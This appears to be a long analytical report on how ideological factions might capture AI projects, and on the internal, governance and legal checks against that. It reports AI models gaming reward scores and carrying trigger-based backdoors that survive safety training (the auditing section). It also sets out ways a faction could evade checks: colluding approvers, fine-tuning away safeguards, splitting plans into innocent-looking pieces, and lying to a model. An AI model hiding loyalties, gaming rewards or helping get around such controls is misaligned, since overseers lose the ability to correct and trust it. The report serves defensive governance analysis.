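Still, Germany might not have built a bomb during the war even if it had kept all its physicists. The Manhattan Project needed more than 100,000 workers and an industry safe from bombing. Dogma weakened Germany and strengthened its enemies, but the shortage of resources alone would probably have prevented a German bomb.

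### Why Stalin protected physics but not genetics

The Soviet Union allows a better comparison, because the same regime treated two sciences differently. Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist, denied that genes exist and claimed that plants could pass on traits acquired from their surroundings. This suited a party that wanted to transform nature quickly. The police arrested Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading geneticist, in 1940, and he died in prison in 1943. In August 1948, Lysenko announced that the Party's leadership had approved his views. Universities stopped teaching genetics, and many biologists lost their jobs. Lysenko kept his political protection until 1964.

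Physicists expected the same treatment. Officials had planned a conference for March 1949 where speakers would denounce relativity and quantum theory as "idealist", a serious charge in an officially materialist state. They cancelled it days before it was due to open. According to a later story, Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the bomb project, had warned that without these theories there would be no bomb. Nobody can confirm the conversation, but physicists kept their theories, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb that August.

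Stalin wanted the bomb urgently, and a failed test would have been obvious. A bad harvest is easier to explain away, because officials can blame the weather, lazy farmers or saboteurs. A regime can therefore keep a false belief for a long time in a field where failures appear slowly or have several possible causes, and drop it where failure would be quick and obvious.

Some problems in AI development are discovered much faster than others. If a doctrine made a model worse at writing code, test scores and customer feedback would reveal it within weeks. But it could take years to discover that a model had bad values, or that it would behave dangerously with more power, and people would disagree about the evidence. A sensible faction would therefore leave the programmers alone and put its doctrine in the model spec. The project could then stay competitive for a long time.

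### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, began in the mid-1980s as a yoga studio in Tokyo and came to believe that it should hasten the end of the world. It had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995, according to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, and one of its leaders put its wealth at about $1.5 billion. It was good at recruiting scientists and engineers, though most of them were young and inexperienced. In March 1995, its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing at least 12 people and injuring thousands. It had also worked on biological weapons, on and off, since 1990, but its attacks with them apparently harmed nobody.

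*Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (Rosenau, 2001) suggests that cults may be the organisations least suited to developing biological weapons, because a paranoid, fantasy-filled and sometimes violent atmosphere is bad for scientific judgement. *Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts* (Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith, 2016) similarly attributes the group's failures to unchecked fantastical thinking, constraints imposed by its own ideology, and capricious leadership.

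Shoko Asahara, the founder of Aum Shinrikyo, had his followers start on biological weapons after a humiliating defeat in the 1990 parliamentary election. They dismantled their facilities later that year because they expected a police raid, then resumed in 1992, apparently on another of his whims. Members also bought land in Australia to look for uranium, and went to Serbia to read Nikola Tesla's writings on machines that could cause earthquakes. When the biological attacks kept failing, Asahara decided that American warnings about such weapons had been a trick to make groups like his waste their time, which spared him from asking whether his own people had made mistakes.

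Dogma isn't the only explanation for Aum's failure. Bleek thinks that several obstacles would each have been enough to stop the group. The head of the biological programme had studied veterinary medicine and virology, but lacked the practical skill that comes only from working with such organisms. Sensible amateurs with no doctrine might have failed for the same reason. Aum also succeeded in making sarin under the same leader and with the same beliefs.

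Aum also couldn't count on all its members. Shortly before the sarin attack, a member assigned to prepare devices for a biological attack on the subway left them empty. Nobody outside Aum knew about the plan, so his refusal was the only obstacle to it.

### Whether AI removes these costs

A faction with capable AI could do without many of the people its doctrine drives away. When Nazi Germany drove out physicists like Hans Bethe in 1933, it had no machines that could replace them. If AI systems could do most of a research team's work, a faction might lose half its scientists and make up for the loss with more computing power. It would also need fewer allies, and an obedient system wouldn't leave the devices empty, as a reluctant member might.

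Timing also helps the faction. Germany dismissed its Jewish physicists in 1933, but the loss did not affect its bomb project until around 1940, and Soviet biology suffered for decades before the regime changed course. If a faction needs to stay ahead for only a year or two to make its control permanent, the damage to its science may come too late to matter. Althaus and his co-authors similarly think that open societies have the advantage in the long run, but that it counts for little if fanatics reach the most powerful AI first.

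A faction's habit of rejecting evidence is harder to fix with automation. If the faction trains its AI to share its dogma, the AI may repeat its owners' mistakes faster. If it leaves the AI free to follow evidence, the AI's answers will sometimes contradict the faction's beliefs, and true believers may not tolerate that. Asahara's followers had trouble telling him he was wrong, and a model that learns to please its leader would have the same problem. A rival whose AI was built to find the truth might then pull ahead.

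How much a faction would lose this way depends on what the dogma is about. DeepSeek's models repeat Communist Party positions on Chinese history and politics and are still good at mathematics and programming, so a narrow falsehood doesn't necessarily make a model worse at other things. The essay also describes an imagined AI that professes the faith to its users but privately reasons from evidence. This AI would stay competent, but its owners would have trained it to deceive the people it works for, and they couldn't be sure that it would deceive people only about religion or politics.

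The doctrine of a faction in an AI company is likely to be about AI itself. People who are certain that a model can't be dangerous, or that every model is, will explain away safety test results that contradict them. Lysenko's dogma about plants damaged agriculture, and a dogma about AI would damage the research that is supposed to keep the faction's own systems under control. So AI probably makes an ideological faction more capable for a while, but also more likely to lose control of what it has built.

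### Ambition and unequal power

Some readers of the essay on fanaticism think it blames the wrong thing. One commenter pointed to the Mongol conquests, which he thought were simply about building an empire. He wrote that a magic wand against fanaticism could prevent the next Hitler but not the next Genghis Khan. He compared ideology to a little man riding an elephant that would trample just as many people without him. In his view, the real danger is unequal power, and the Mongols and European colonists took what they wanted because the Mongols had a better way of fighting and the colonists had better weapons.

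One of the essay's authors replied that a wand that might have prevented or reduced eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800 would be worth having. The authors attribute 69 per cent of deaths from mass violence in that period to fanatical actors and 16 per cent to non-fanatical ones. They also cite scholars who think Genghis Khan came to believe that heaven had granted him the right to rule the world. The critic thought this example weak, because the early Mongol Empire tolerated many religions. Another reader doubted that anyone conquers without at least believing that conquest is good. But if that belief counts as an ideology, every conqueror has one, so the term can't distinguish ideologues from other conquerors.

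The starting date of 1800 excludes the critic's best examples, which are the Mongols, the conquest of the Americas and most of the Atlantic slave trade. By the study's own account, competition for power also played a part in essentially all the atrocities it covers.

The author also argued that unequal power has the opposite effect from the one the critic described, because states of about equal strength fight costly wars, whereas when one state dominates, the others give in. From 1990 to about 2015, the United States was far stronger than any other state, and the author called this one of the most peaceful periods in terms of both wars between states and mass atrocities. The claim holds up better for wars than for atrocities, because the Rwandan genocide of 1994 killed at least half a million people. However, a fanatical ethnic ideology helped to drive that genocide, which supports the author's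 larger case. The argument also misses part of the critic's point. If a weak people submits without a fight, there is no war to count, but the strong can still do what they like to them.

The author replied that the values of whoever holds the power matter most. The critic answered that nobody can guarantee a benevolent power will stay benevolent. Other people could correct it later only if they had some power over it, so the critic thought the only real safeguard was to spread power out from the start. A third commenter was wary of making that a general rule, because powerful states have spread some good things, including traditions of careful philosophy, along with the bad. He didn't defend the conquests, but he wanted another way to spread good things before anyone abolished unequal power.

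For an AI project, the critic has the better argument about prevention. A founder with admirable values can change his mind, retire or lose a power struggle, and whoever comes next inherits the same control. Another reader of the essay thought that if the United States won the race to build AI far more capable than people, it would by default stop being a liberal democracy, because a chief executive or a board would control the systems, unless the government recognized the danger in time. That could happen without any fanatics, but the critic's argument doesn't address how bad the result would be, and ideology still matters to that.

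### Chance of attempt, chance of success, and harm

Althaus et al. concede that fanatics may be only somewhat more likely than other people to attempt a coup, so their argument depends on what happens after a coup. An ordinary ambitious ruler would probably keep some humility and concern for others, while a malevolent fanatic with absolute power might cause orders of magnitude more suffering.

The argument is easier to examine as a multiplication:

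expected harm = chance of an attempt × chance that it succeeds × harm if it succeeds

The numbers below are invented, and only the comparison between rows matters. The harm from an ordinary ambitious ruler counts as one unit. The fanatical faction is twice as likely as that ruler to try and, because of the handicaps above, half as likely to succeed.

| Who tries | Chance of attempt | Chance of success | Harm | Expected harm |
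|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious leader with no doctrine | 1% | 10% | 1 | 0.001 |
| Committed faction, not fanatical | 2% | 10% | 1 | 0.002 |
| Fanatical faction | 2% | 5% | 100 | 0.1 |

The fanatical faction comes out a hundred times worse than the ambitious leader entirely because of the harm column, since its greater willingness to try and its lower chance of success cancel out. Using other plausible chances of success wouldn't change the result much, because the two shares from the RAND data, 4 and 10 per cent, differ by a factor of only 2.5. A guess about harm could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

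The table also compares one ambitious leader with one fanatical faction, but ambitious people are far more common than fanatics near the top of a company. If there are 50 such leaders for every fanatical faction, together they account for 0.05 units of expected harm, and the faction's 0.1 is only twice as much. If a fanatical regime would be ten times as bad as an ordinary dictatorship, rather than a hundred times, the faction's figure falls to 0.01, a fifth of the leaders' total. With these chances of attempt and success, fanaticism is the bigger worry only if its harm multiplier is greater than the number of ambitious leaders per fanatical faction.

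There is very little evidence about that multiplier. It could be high because a fanatic may want his enemies to suffer, while a conqueror who only wants to rule has no reason to torment people who obey him. The paper adds that pure conquerors could still reflect on their goals and strike bargains, which fanatics refuse to do. But some of the harm would be the same under either, because a dictatorship that AI made permanent would deprive everyone of the chance to choose another government.

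The answer also depends on whose suffering counts. If only the deaths of people alive today count, there is a limit to how much worse the fanatic can be, because neither kind of ruler can kill more people than exist. The "orders of magnitude" estimate is based on imagined regimes that last a very long time and might use AI to punish vast numbers of people or digital minds. Someone who finds such futures too speculative to plan for should use a much lower multiplier, and would then worry more about ambition.

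The factor of 100 does not apply in either case to the factions that have appeared in AI companies. Safety advocates and accelerationists may be certain of themselves, but there is no good evidence that they hate an out-group or would use violence, so they belong in the middle row of the table at most. That row's expected harm is twice the ambitious leader's only because of the table's assumption that people with a cause are twice as likely to try.

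A project's managers can act before they settle the multiplier, because halving the chance that an attempt succeeds halves the expected harm in every row.

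## Checks inside a project

A project can make capture harder by limiting what any insider can do alone. It can also choose its staff carefully, give someone the power to dismiss its leaders, and train its AI to refuse improper orders. Most of these checks work better against one person than against several colleagues who cover for one another.

### Limits on access

Davidson and colleagues want different teams to control different stages of a model's development. One team would write the model spec, and a second would write general software for turning any spec into training data. A third would use that software to produce the data for a particular model, and a fourth would train it. If an engineer slipped a political bias into the data, the training team could compare the data with a spec that someone else wrote. Davidson and colleagues would keep human teams in charge of separate stages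 even after AI could do all the work.

Separation of duties mainly stops a few engineers from secretly changing a model's values. A faction can defeat it by placing someone in each team it needs, or by winning over a manager who can waive the rule. It may also wait for its members to gain more access. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), a paper on personnel security and AI, notes that insiders typically acquire more access than their role gives them. A company therefore has to withdraw old permissions when people change jobs.

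When training ends, the company can compute a hash of the model's weights, a short string of characters that changes if even one weight changes. If several people keep the original hash in separate places, any of them can later check whether someone has altered the model. The hash cannot reveal a change somebody made during training. Developers also update their models often, so someone has to vouch for each new hash.

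Models without safeguards need tighter limits, because a faction could use one to plan its campaign or deceive colleagues. A company can limit staff to an interface that records every request, or require several people to approve each use. It could also remove the safeguards from a copy for each test and delete that copy afterwards, rather than keep such models permanently. But researchers routinely fine-tune models (train them further on small sets of data), and any fine-tuning run could remove the safeguards. A company could test every fine-tuned model automatically, though Davidson and colleagues warn that the person who trained it might game the test.

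Logs help reviewers notice a pattern that no single request would reveal, such as 300 questions about the weaknesses of particular directors. But reviewing logs afterwards would come too late if the conspirators needed only one answer to do the damage. Companies also have a legal reason to keep fewer logs, since a court can demand them as evidence.

Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had strengthened its requirement for two people to authorise access to model weights, and that it limited how fast data could leave its systems. But the security standard it was trying to meet explicitly excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats it covered. xAI did not promise to review every change to Grok's instructions until after someone had bypassed its existing review. No frontier developer appears to have published a rule that would stop its chief executive from using a model without safeguards.

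### The two-person rule

American nuclear forces require at least two authorised people to be present whenever anyone handles a weapon, and each must be able to recognise a wrong or unauthorised act by the other. An AI project could apply the same rule to copying weights, changing the model spec or running a model without safeguards.

Suppose that 10 per cent of the people who can approve such requests belong to a faction, and that software picks two approvers at random from a large pool for each request. Both will be members 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent of the time. If nothing happens after a refusal, the faction can keep asking. It has an even chance of at least one success by its 69th attempt, and a chance of 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent, by its 100th.

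Now suppose that approvers report some refusals, and that the first report ends the faction's campaign. If they report a share r of refusals, each attempt has a 0.01 chance of success and a 0.99r chance of exposing the faction. A faction that keeps trying until one or the other happens succeeds with probability

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99r)

| Share of refusals that approvers report | Chance that the faction eventually succeeds |
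|---|---|
| All | 1% |
| Half | 2% |
| One in ten | 9% |
| One in a hundred | 50% |
| None | 100% |

Reporting has to be routine, but it doesn't have to be perfect. Engineers will make honest mistakes, so a report should lead to a few questions rather than an accusation. Few people will report a colleague if it feels like accusing them.

Approvers must also be chosen at random. If people can choose who approves their requests, a faction needs only two members in the pool to get everything approved. If the requester counts as one of the two approvers, only the other is drawn at random, and the faction's chance on each attempt rises from 1 to 10 per cent. Drawing approvers from the requester's own team is also risky, because like-minded people gather in the same teams. In a team where 30 per cent belong to the faction, two randomly chosen approvers are both members 9 per cent of the time.

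Careless approvers can do more damage than disloyal ones. Suppose the other 90 per cent approve one bad request in five because they don't read requests properly. Each approver then accepts a bad request with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28, and two approvers both accept it 7.8 per cent of the time, nearly eight times as often as before. This matters a great deal where AI writes most of the code and engineers have far more to review than they did two years ago. AI reviewers could help, but several copies of one model may share a flaw or hidden loyalty, so they should count as one approver.

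Davidson and colleagues want more than one person to review all the code that goes into a model. They expect that code for a sophisticated secret loyalty would be specific enough for an honest reviewer to catch, but accept that two people could conspire to write and approve it. If a tenth of possible approvers belong to the faction, the chance that all those picked at random are members is 1 per cent with two approvers and 0.1 per cent with three. Even with three, a faction that could make 100 attempts without being reported would have about a 10 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A faction that only wants to obstruct needs just one member among the approvers, and the chance of that rises from 19 per cent with two approvers to 27 per cent with three.

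### Vetting conduct and vetting belief

A company can also try to keep a faction's members out of sensitive posts. Similarly, the US military has used its Personnel Reliability Program since the early 1960s to decide who may work with nuclear weapons. Officials interview candidates and check their background, medical history and work record before certifying them. After certification, supervisors and colleagues keep watching for signs of trouble, such as drug use, heavy drinking or erratic behaviour, and must report them. A commander can suspend someone from nuclear duties while officials investigate.

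Observing staff after hiring matters because, according to Martin and Mercer, most known insiders turned against their organisation after joining it. Linwei Ding, for instance, had worked at Google for three years before he began copying its files. Planned infiltration is less common, although a successful infiltrator may never appear in the statistics. Martin and Mercer also warn that many established practices in personnel security have little evidence behind them.

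The nuclear programme has failed when colleagues protected one another. In 2014, the Air Force found that dozens of missile launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had cheated on proficiency tests, or had known about the cheating and not reported it. Members of a faction are often friends, so a programme that relies on people to report one another will struggle against them.

Martin and Mercer describe a common model of trustworthiness with four parts: good intentions, integrity, competence and consistency. Managers can judge the last three largely from what people do. At an AI company, they could look for employees who bypass reviews, copy files they don't need, hide outside jobs or lie about what a change to the code does. Intentions are harder to see, which tempts managers to ask about beliefs instead.

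Belief tests are unfair because most people who hold a suspect belief will never act on it. Suppose 265 of a company's 5,300 employees hold some strong view about AI, and two of them would sabotage a model, as would one employee who doesn't hold the view. Dismissing all 265 would remove 263 harmless people and leave one saboteur in place.

Loyalty tests are also easy to fake. In 1949, the University of California began requiring its staff to swear that they were not communists. It dismissed 31 professors who refused to sign, although it didn't accuse any of them of being a communist. A secret communist could have signed and kept the job. So the oath removed people who wouldn't say something they objected to, and those are the people a company would most want as approvers.

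Whoever runs a belief test can use it against opponents, as Robert Oppenheimer's enemies used the review of his security clearance. Biased vetting would also weaken the two-person rule. If a faction with 10 per cent of the approvers runs the vetting and removes half of the others, its share rises to 18 per cent. The chance that two randomly chosen approvers both belong to the faction then rises from 1 per cent to 3.3 per cent.

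Even a test of conduct can start to become a test of belief when managers treat awkward questions as a sign of unreliability. In 1973, Major Harold Hering, who was training to launch nuclear missiles, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the training and later discharged him. An engineer who asks who could stop the chief executive from misusing a model is raising much the same concern. A company that wants its checks to work should keep that engineer.

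The Financial Times reported in 2024 that Google and OpenAI had tightened their screening of staff because of concern about Chinese espionage. AI companies disclose little about how they screen staff, and none appears to have published criteria as detailed as the nuclear programme's. Companies with a mission also commonly ask job candidates what they think of it. The question is reasonable, but it selects for shared belief, and a company that asks it for years may end up with fewer people who would notice when that belief leads to bad decisions.

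### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Access rules and vetting do little to constrain the executives who write them. Only a board can dismiss those executives, and Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to choose most of its board. The Trust is meant to have five trustees, who vote as a unit through a single share.

Anthropic's board has seven directors. The trustees elect three, and the other shareholders elect three in a vote that the founders control. The trustees also nominate the seventh, but appointing or removing that person requires the consent of the board's nominating committee. Observers expect the founders to control the committee, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*.

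The Trust's majority therefore depends on the seventh seat. If that seat fell vacant and the committee rejected every nominee, the board would be split three to three. If the seventh director sided with the founders, the trustees could not replace that director without the committee's agreement. The trustees also cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. They would need four directors willing to do it, and could choose only three freely.

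Together, all seven founders and a majority of shareholders with voting rights can also abolish the Trust, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), which appeared after the company listed its shares on 19 November. Any one founder can therefore block this, although ordinary votes need only four of the seven.

Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor quoted in the same article, thinks founders and employees could ally against the trustees in a dispute over delaying a model for more safety tests. Employees held an estimated $232 billion of Anthropic's stock at the listing, or about $44 million each on average. A long delay could cost many of them a lot of money, so such an alliance could form without a shared ideology.

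A faction could try to capture the Trust itself. Anthropic says that existing trustees select new ones in consultation with the company. If they decide by majority, three trustees who agreed could fill every vacancy with allies and keep control indefinitely. The first five trustees, in 2023, included an AI safety researcher and the head of an effective altruist organisation, which critics could take as a sign that one movement had strong influence over the Trust. Later appointments came from other fields. Richard Fontaine is a national security expert, and Chris Stubbs, who joined in October 2026, is an astrophysicist (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). thezvi thinks the Trust now looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

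The company could also gain influence over the trustees. The rule against their having a financial stake in Anthropic doesn't stop them from hoping for a job there. Anthropic announced that Tino Cuéllar, a Stanford law professor and former judge who became a trustee in January 2026, had stepped down to join the company. There is no evidence that the prospect of a job affected his decisions as a trustee. A waiting period between the two roles would remove such doubts.

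The Trust will matter more later, since thezvi expects it to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. After the founders' special share disappears, the board will split into three groups of similar size, with directors serving three-year terms, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. If the board still has seven members and one group comes up for election each year, a faction would have to win two elections in a row to replace most of the directors. This would slow both a takeover and any attempt to reverse it.

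Anthropic's charter also offers some protection, because the directors would have to follow its provisions on public benefit even if somebody with no commitment to the company's mission obtained the Trust's share. But experts quoted in La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* say that the company has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. A faction with four directors could defend almost any policy, perhaps sincerely, as good for humanity.

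### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation has more formal power than Anthropic's Trust. An agreement that OpenAI reached with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025 lets the Foundation appoint and remove all the directors of the commercial company. The Foundation's safety and security committee can also stop the release of a model.

The Foundation's directors choose their own successors, so a majority of its board could keep control of both the Foundation and the company. When the arrangement began, nearly all of them, including Sam Altman, also sat on the company's board. Two boards with the same members provide little more protection than one, because the directors would have to overrule their own bad decisions. The 2023 crisis also showed that a board's legal power to dismiss a chief executive is of limited use if the staff threaten to leave with him.

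Unlike Anthropic's shareholders, who can abolish the Trust, OpenAI's cannot abolish the Foundation, but OpenAI could try to renegotiate its agreement with the attorneys general. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) quoted an academic who said he wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked for changes should its structure make it hard to go public at a reasonable valuation. Whether the Foundation keeps its powers may therefore depend on these two elected officials as well as on its own directors.

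### What model specs say about seizing power

If AI does the work that soldiers, officials and engineers once did, it could also refuse as they sometimes did. Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 notes that people who seize power illegitimately have always needed many others to cooperate, and asks Claude to think of itself as one of those "many hands". One of its few absolute rules is that Claude must never help any person or group gain extreme and illegitimate control over society, the military or the economy, whatever instructions or arguments it is given, including by Anthropic.

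Under the constitution, legitimacy depends on whether someone is gaining power through a fair process or through fraud, coercion and deception. It also depends on whether courts, elections or a free press can still hold that person to account, and whether the person is acting openly.

The constitution also covers a breakaway faction. If Claude has strong evidence that somebody has stolen its weights, or that someone at Anthropic is trying to train it without authorisation, it should stop helping and become passive, but it shouldn't lie to those people or sabotage their work. However, Anthropic's official decision-making processes have the final say on safety, so Claude would obey a faction that captured those processes in most cases. Only the absolute prohibitions and Claude's own ethical objections would limit what the faction could get it to do.

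OpenAI added "red-line principles" to its Model Spec in September 2025. They state that humanity should control how people use AI and how developers shape its behaviour. They rule out using OpenAI's models for persecution, mass surveillance, large-scale manipulation or eroding participation in civic processes. A coup would probably involve several of these abuses, but the principles address seizures of power less directly than Anthropic's constitution does.

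A rule that AI must obey the law would leave gaps. Davidson and colleagues point out that inserting a secret loyalty into a model may not be illegal, so they want developers to prohibit it separately. In particular, models that do AI research should refuse to help anyone bypass the project's security or hide a loyalty in another model. They also want AI systems to alert independent people when someone asks for help with a coup. Anthropic's constitution is more cautious and for now tells Claude to rule out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without authorisation, because its judgement may not be good enough and mistakes could do harm. This restriction is sensible while models make many mistakes, but it means a faction would have less to fear from Claude than from a human employee.

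A faction could get around these clauses in several ways. It could divide its plan into pieces that look like ordinary political work, lie to the model about who is asking and why, or fine-tune the safeguards away. It could also use a different model, since Anthropic's constitution covers only the company's main, generally available models, and some of its specialised ones don't fully fit it. Davidson and colleagues want several independent groups to test models in a very wide range of situations to find where the models would still help a faction.

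### Auditing models for hidden aims

A model that follows its spec in every test may still have a secret loyalty. In an alignment audit, investigators try to find out whether a model has aims that its developers haven't disclosed. In the best-known experiment, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model in 2025 to exploit errors in the scoring system that developers use to reward good answers. For example, the model had learned that the system gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so it added chocolate where it didn't belong.

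Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data all found the hidden aim within three days. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find the aim. Davidson and colleagues conclude that auditors need full access to a model's internals and training data, and ideally to the training code and the record of every change to that code.

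An auditor looking for a faction's work would have a harder job, because Marks and colleagues left the evidence in the training data, while conspirators would try to disguise or delete it. Evan Hubinger and colleagues showed in 2024 that hidden behaviour can survive safety training. Their model wrote secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and inserted flaws when the year was 2024. Anthropic researchers later detected such models with high accuracy from the models' internal activity, but they had built the models themselves and knew what to look for.

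Since releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic has published assessments of its main new models that include a search for hidden goals. Its researchers, with help from other AI models, question the new model in many invented situations and examine its internal activity. The assessments are mainly meant to find aims that nobody intended. An executive who had ordered a loyalty built into a model might also be able to choose the auditors, restrict their data or decide what they published.

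A company could test whether its defences work together by asking a trusted team to attack them. Davidson and colleagues propose that the team try to obtain a model without safeguards and to insert a secret loyalty, under conditions as realistic as possible. If the auditors didn't find the loyalty, the company would know that passing an audit meant little.

### When leaders rewrite the rules

A chief executive may be able to waive the approval rules, reassign the auditors and order a new model spec. Davidson and colleagues accept that a powerful leader could remove many of the protections they recommend, but still expect these protections to reduce the risk substantially.

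Some changes need other people's consent. Anthropic's founders can't abolish the Trust if one of them objects, and OpenAI would have to persuade the attorneys general before changing its agreement with them. Internal policies are weaker because a company can drop them as easily as it adopted them. Davidson and colleagues think efficient checks will last longer. An executive has a much poorer excuse for abolishing a review that takes ten minutes than one that delays research by a week.

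Other changes are visible to outsiders, who would probably notice within a day if OpenAI or Anthropic deleted the passages on power from its published spec. But outsiders see only the text, not the training, and noticing a change doesn't necessarily stop it. In 2025, Google publicly dropped its commitment not to build AI for weapons and did not reinstate it.

Davidson and colleagues also argue that many people would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity. A leader might never consider it until a model without safeguards pointed out that seizing power was the best way to achieve their aims and supplied a plausibly deniable plan. A rule that kept the leader away from such a model could prevent the attempt, even if a determined person could get around it. Nobody knows today who will be in a position to seize power, so even powerful leaders have a reason to support limits that would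 protect them from somebody else.

Both arguments are weaker against a committed faction, which doesn't wait for a model to suggest taking control and may believe that its own side will hold that control. The obstacle for such a faction is the number of people it has to persuade, deceive or replace. That number is largest while the project still needs its engineers to carry out a change, so approval rules and audits are easier to establish and defend now than they will be once AI can do the engineers' work.

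## Checks from outside a project

A chief executive who dislikes an internal auditor's findings can move the auditor to another job, but nobody at the company can reassign a judge or a regulator. An outside auditor is similarly independent only if someone other than the company pays for the work and the company can't withdraw access in response to unwelcome questions. In late 2026, few arrangements for examining frontier AI projects met both conditions.

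Most outside checks were meant to prevent accidents and misuse, such as a model that helps a terrorist make a virus, or agents that break out of a test. A faction that rewrote a model spec might cause neither, and the model could pass every test for both.

### What the laws cover

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts its heaviest duties on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computer operations and take in over $500 million a year. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The summaries matter because a captured model might never go on sale. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

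The law's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out most kinds of capture. The definition covers only cases where a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must also do this by helping someone make weapons of mass destruction, committing serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A model that secretly obeys the chief executive may not count as evading its developer's control.

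Still, the framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes, including changes by its own staff. The company also must not make materially false statements about whether it follows the framework. A faction that tampered with a model would therefore probably have to break a published rule and then lie about it.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an office inside the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

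The EU AI Act gives outsiders the strongest right of access. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce "systemic" risks since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce this a year later. The Commission can demand access to a model, appoint independent experts to evaluate it, and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. A code of practice that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed lists harmful manipulation among the risks they must always assess, which might cover a faction's use of a model to sway voters. But the Act exempts AI built exclusively for military or national security purposes, so it would not apply to a captured defence programme.

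Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. An audit is a more serious obstacle to a faction than a disclosure requirement, because someone outside the company looks at the evidence. But a company could train a model, use it and retire it between two audits.

Two California bills from 2025 deal with the auditors. SB 813, as introduced, would let the attorney general license private bodies to certify models, and would give certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. AB 1405 would create a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct.

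The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has the most signatories among American developers but the least force. The leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the companies voluntarily accept four layers of control in the one-page document. Each company monitors its models, has an internal team check the monitoring, hires an outside auditor or evaluator, and appoints an independent board committee to receive the reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new legal duties (Mascellino, 2026, in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*) and names no common auditor or testing method (Kumari, in *US AI accord*). Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors, though she has an interest in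 the question because her company sells accredited AI audits.

The White House's four-point AI accord calls for outside evaluators to check whether a company's controls are "operating as intended" (quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). This wording is a weak protection against capture, because if the people in charge intend a model to put them first, controls that protect this loyalty are operating as intended. An auditor would need another standard to compare the model with, such as the published model spec.

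| Instrument | Binding force | Kind of capture covered |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Law since January 2026 | Tampering with weights by insiders; false statements about safeguards |
| New York RAISE Act | Law, effective January 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 |
| EU AI Act | Law; the Commission can enforce it since August 2026 | Large-scale manipulation; nothing in purely military projects |
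| Illinois SB 315 | Annual independent audits from 2028 | Whatever the auditors have to check |
| California SB 813 | Bill of 2025 for voluntary certification | None directly |
| California AB 1405 | Bill of 2025 for a register of auditors | Misconduct by auditors |
| White House accord | Voluntary | None directly |
| Anthropic's access for METR | Voluntary agreement | Could reveal capture, though that isn't its main purpose |
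| OpenAI's embedded assessments | Voluntary agreements | Models that work against their developer, but not for its leaders |

Officials can also act under laws that have nothing to do with AI. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July, which he called one of 80 known incidents. He relies on public nuisance law and the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported that he wants a judge to order changes at the company and make it give up profits from the practices he objects to. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found.

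The suit concerns an accident, but a court can order a company to hand over documents and make its executives testify. Much of what outsiders know about OpenAI's 2023 crisis comes from such testimony, but it was given two or more years later, and a delay that long means it would do little to hinder a faction that needed only a year.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside testers used to see a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model could do damage inside the company or tamper with its successor months earlier. Apollo, which tests models for deception, therefore wants evaluators to work inside companies with the same access as employees. Testing shortly before release is also too late to guard against capture, since a faction would most want to alter the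 internal models that help build the next ones.

METR, a nonprofit that measures what frontier models can do, tried a milder version in 2025 when it reviewed an Anthropic risk report. Anthropic gave METR unredacted internal documents, answered its questions in writing and let it interview key employees.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised to embed independent evaluators at Anthropic, and Sam Altman quickly promised the same for OpenAI. Anthropic acted first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) on 15 October that a METR team had begun work. Its conditions for evaluators include holding no equity in the company. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic can't veto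 what METR publishes. It can require redactions in a few categories agreed in advance, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

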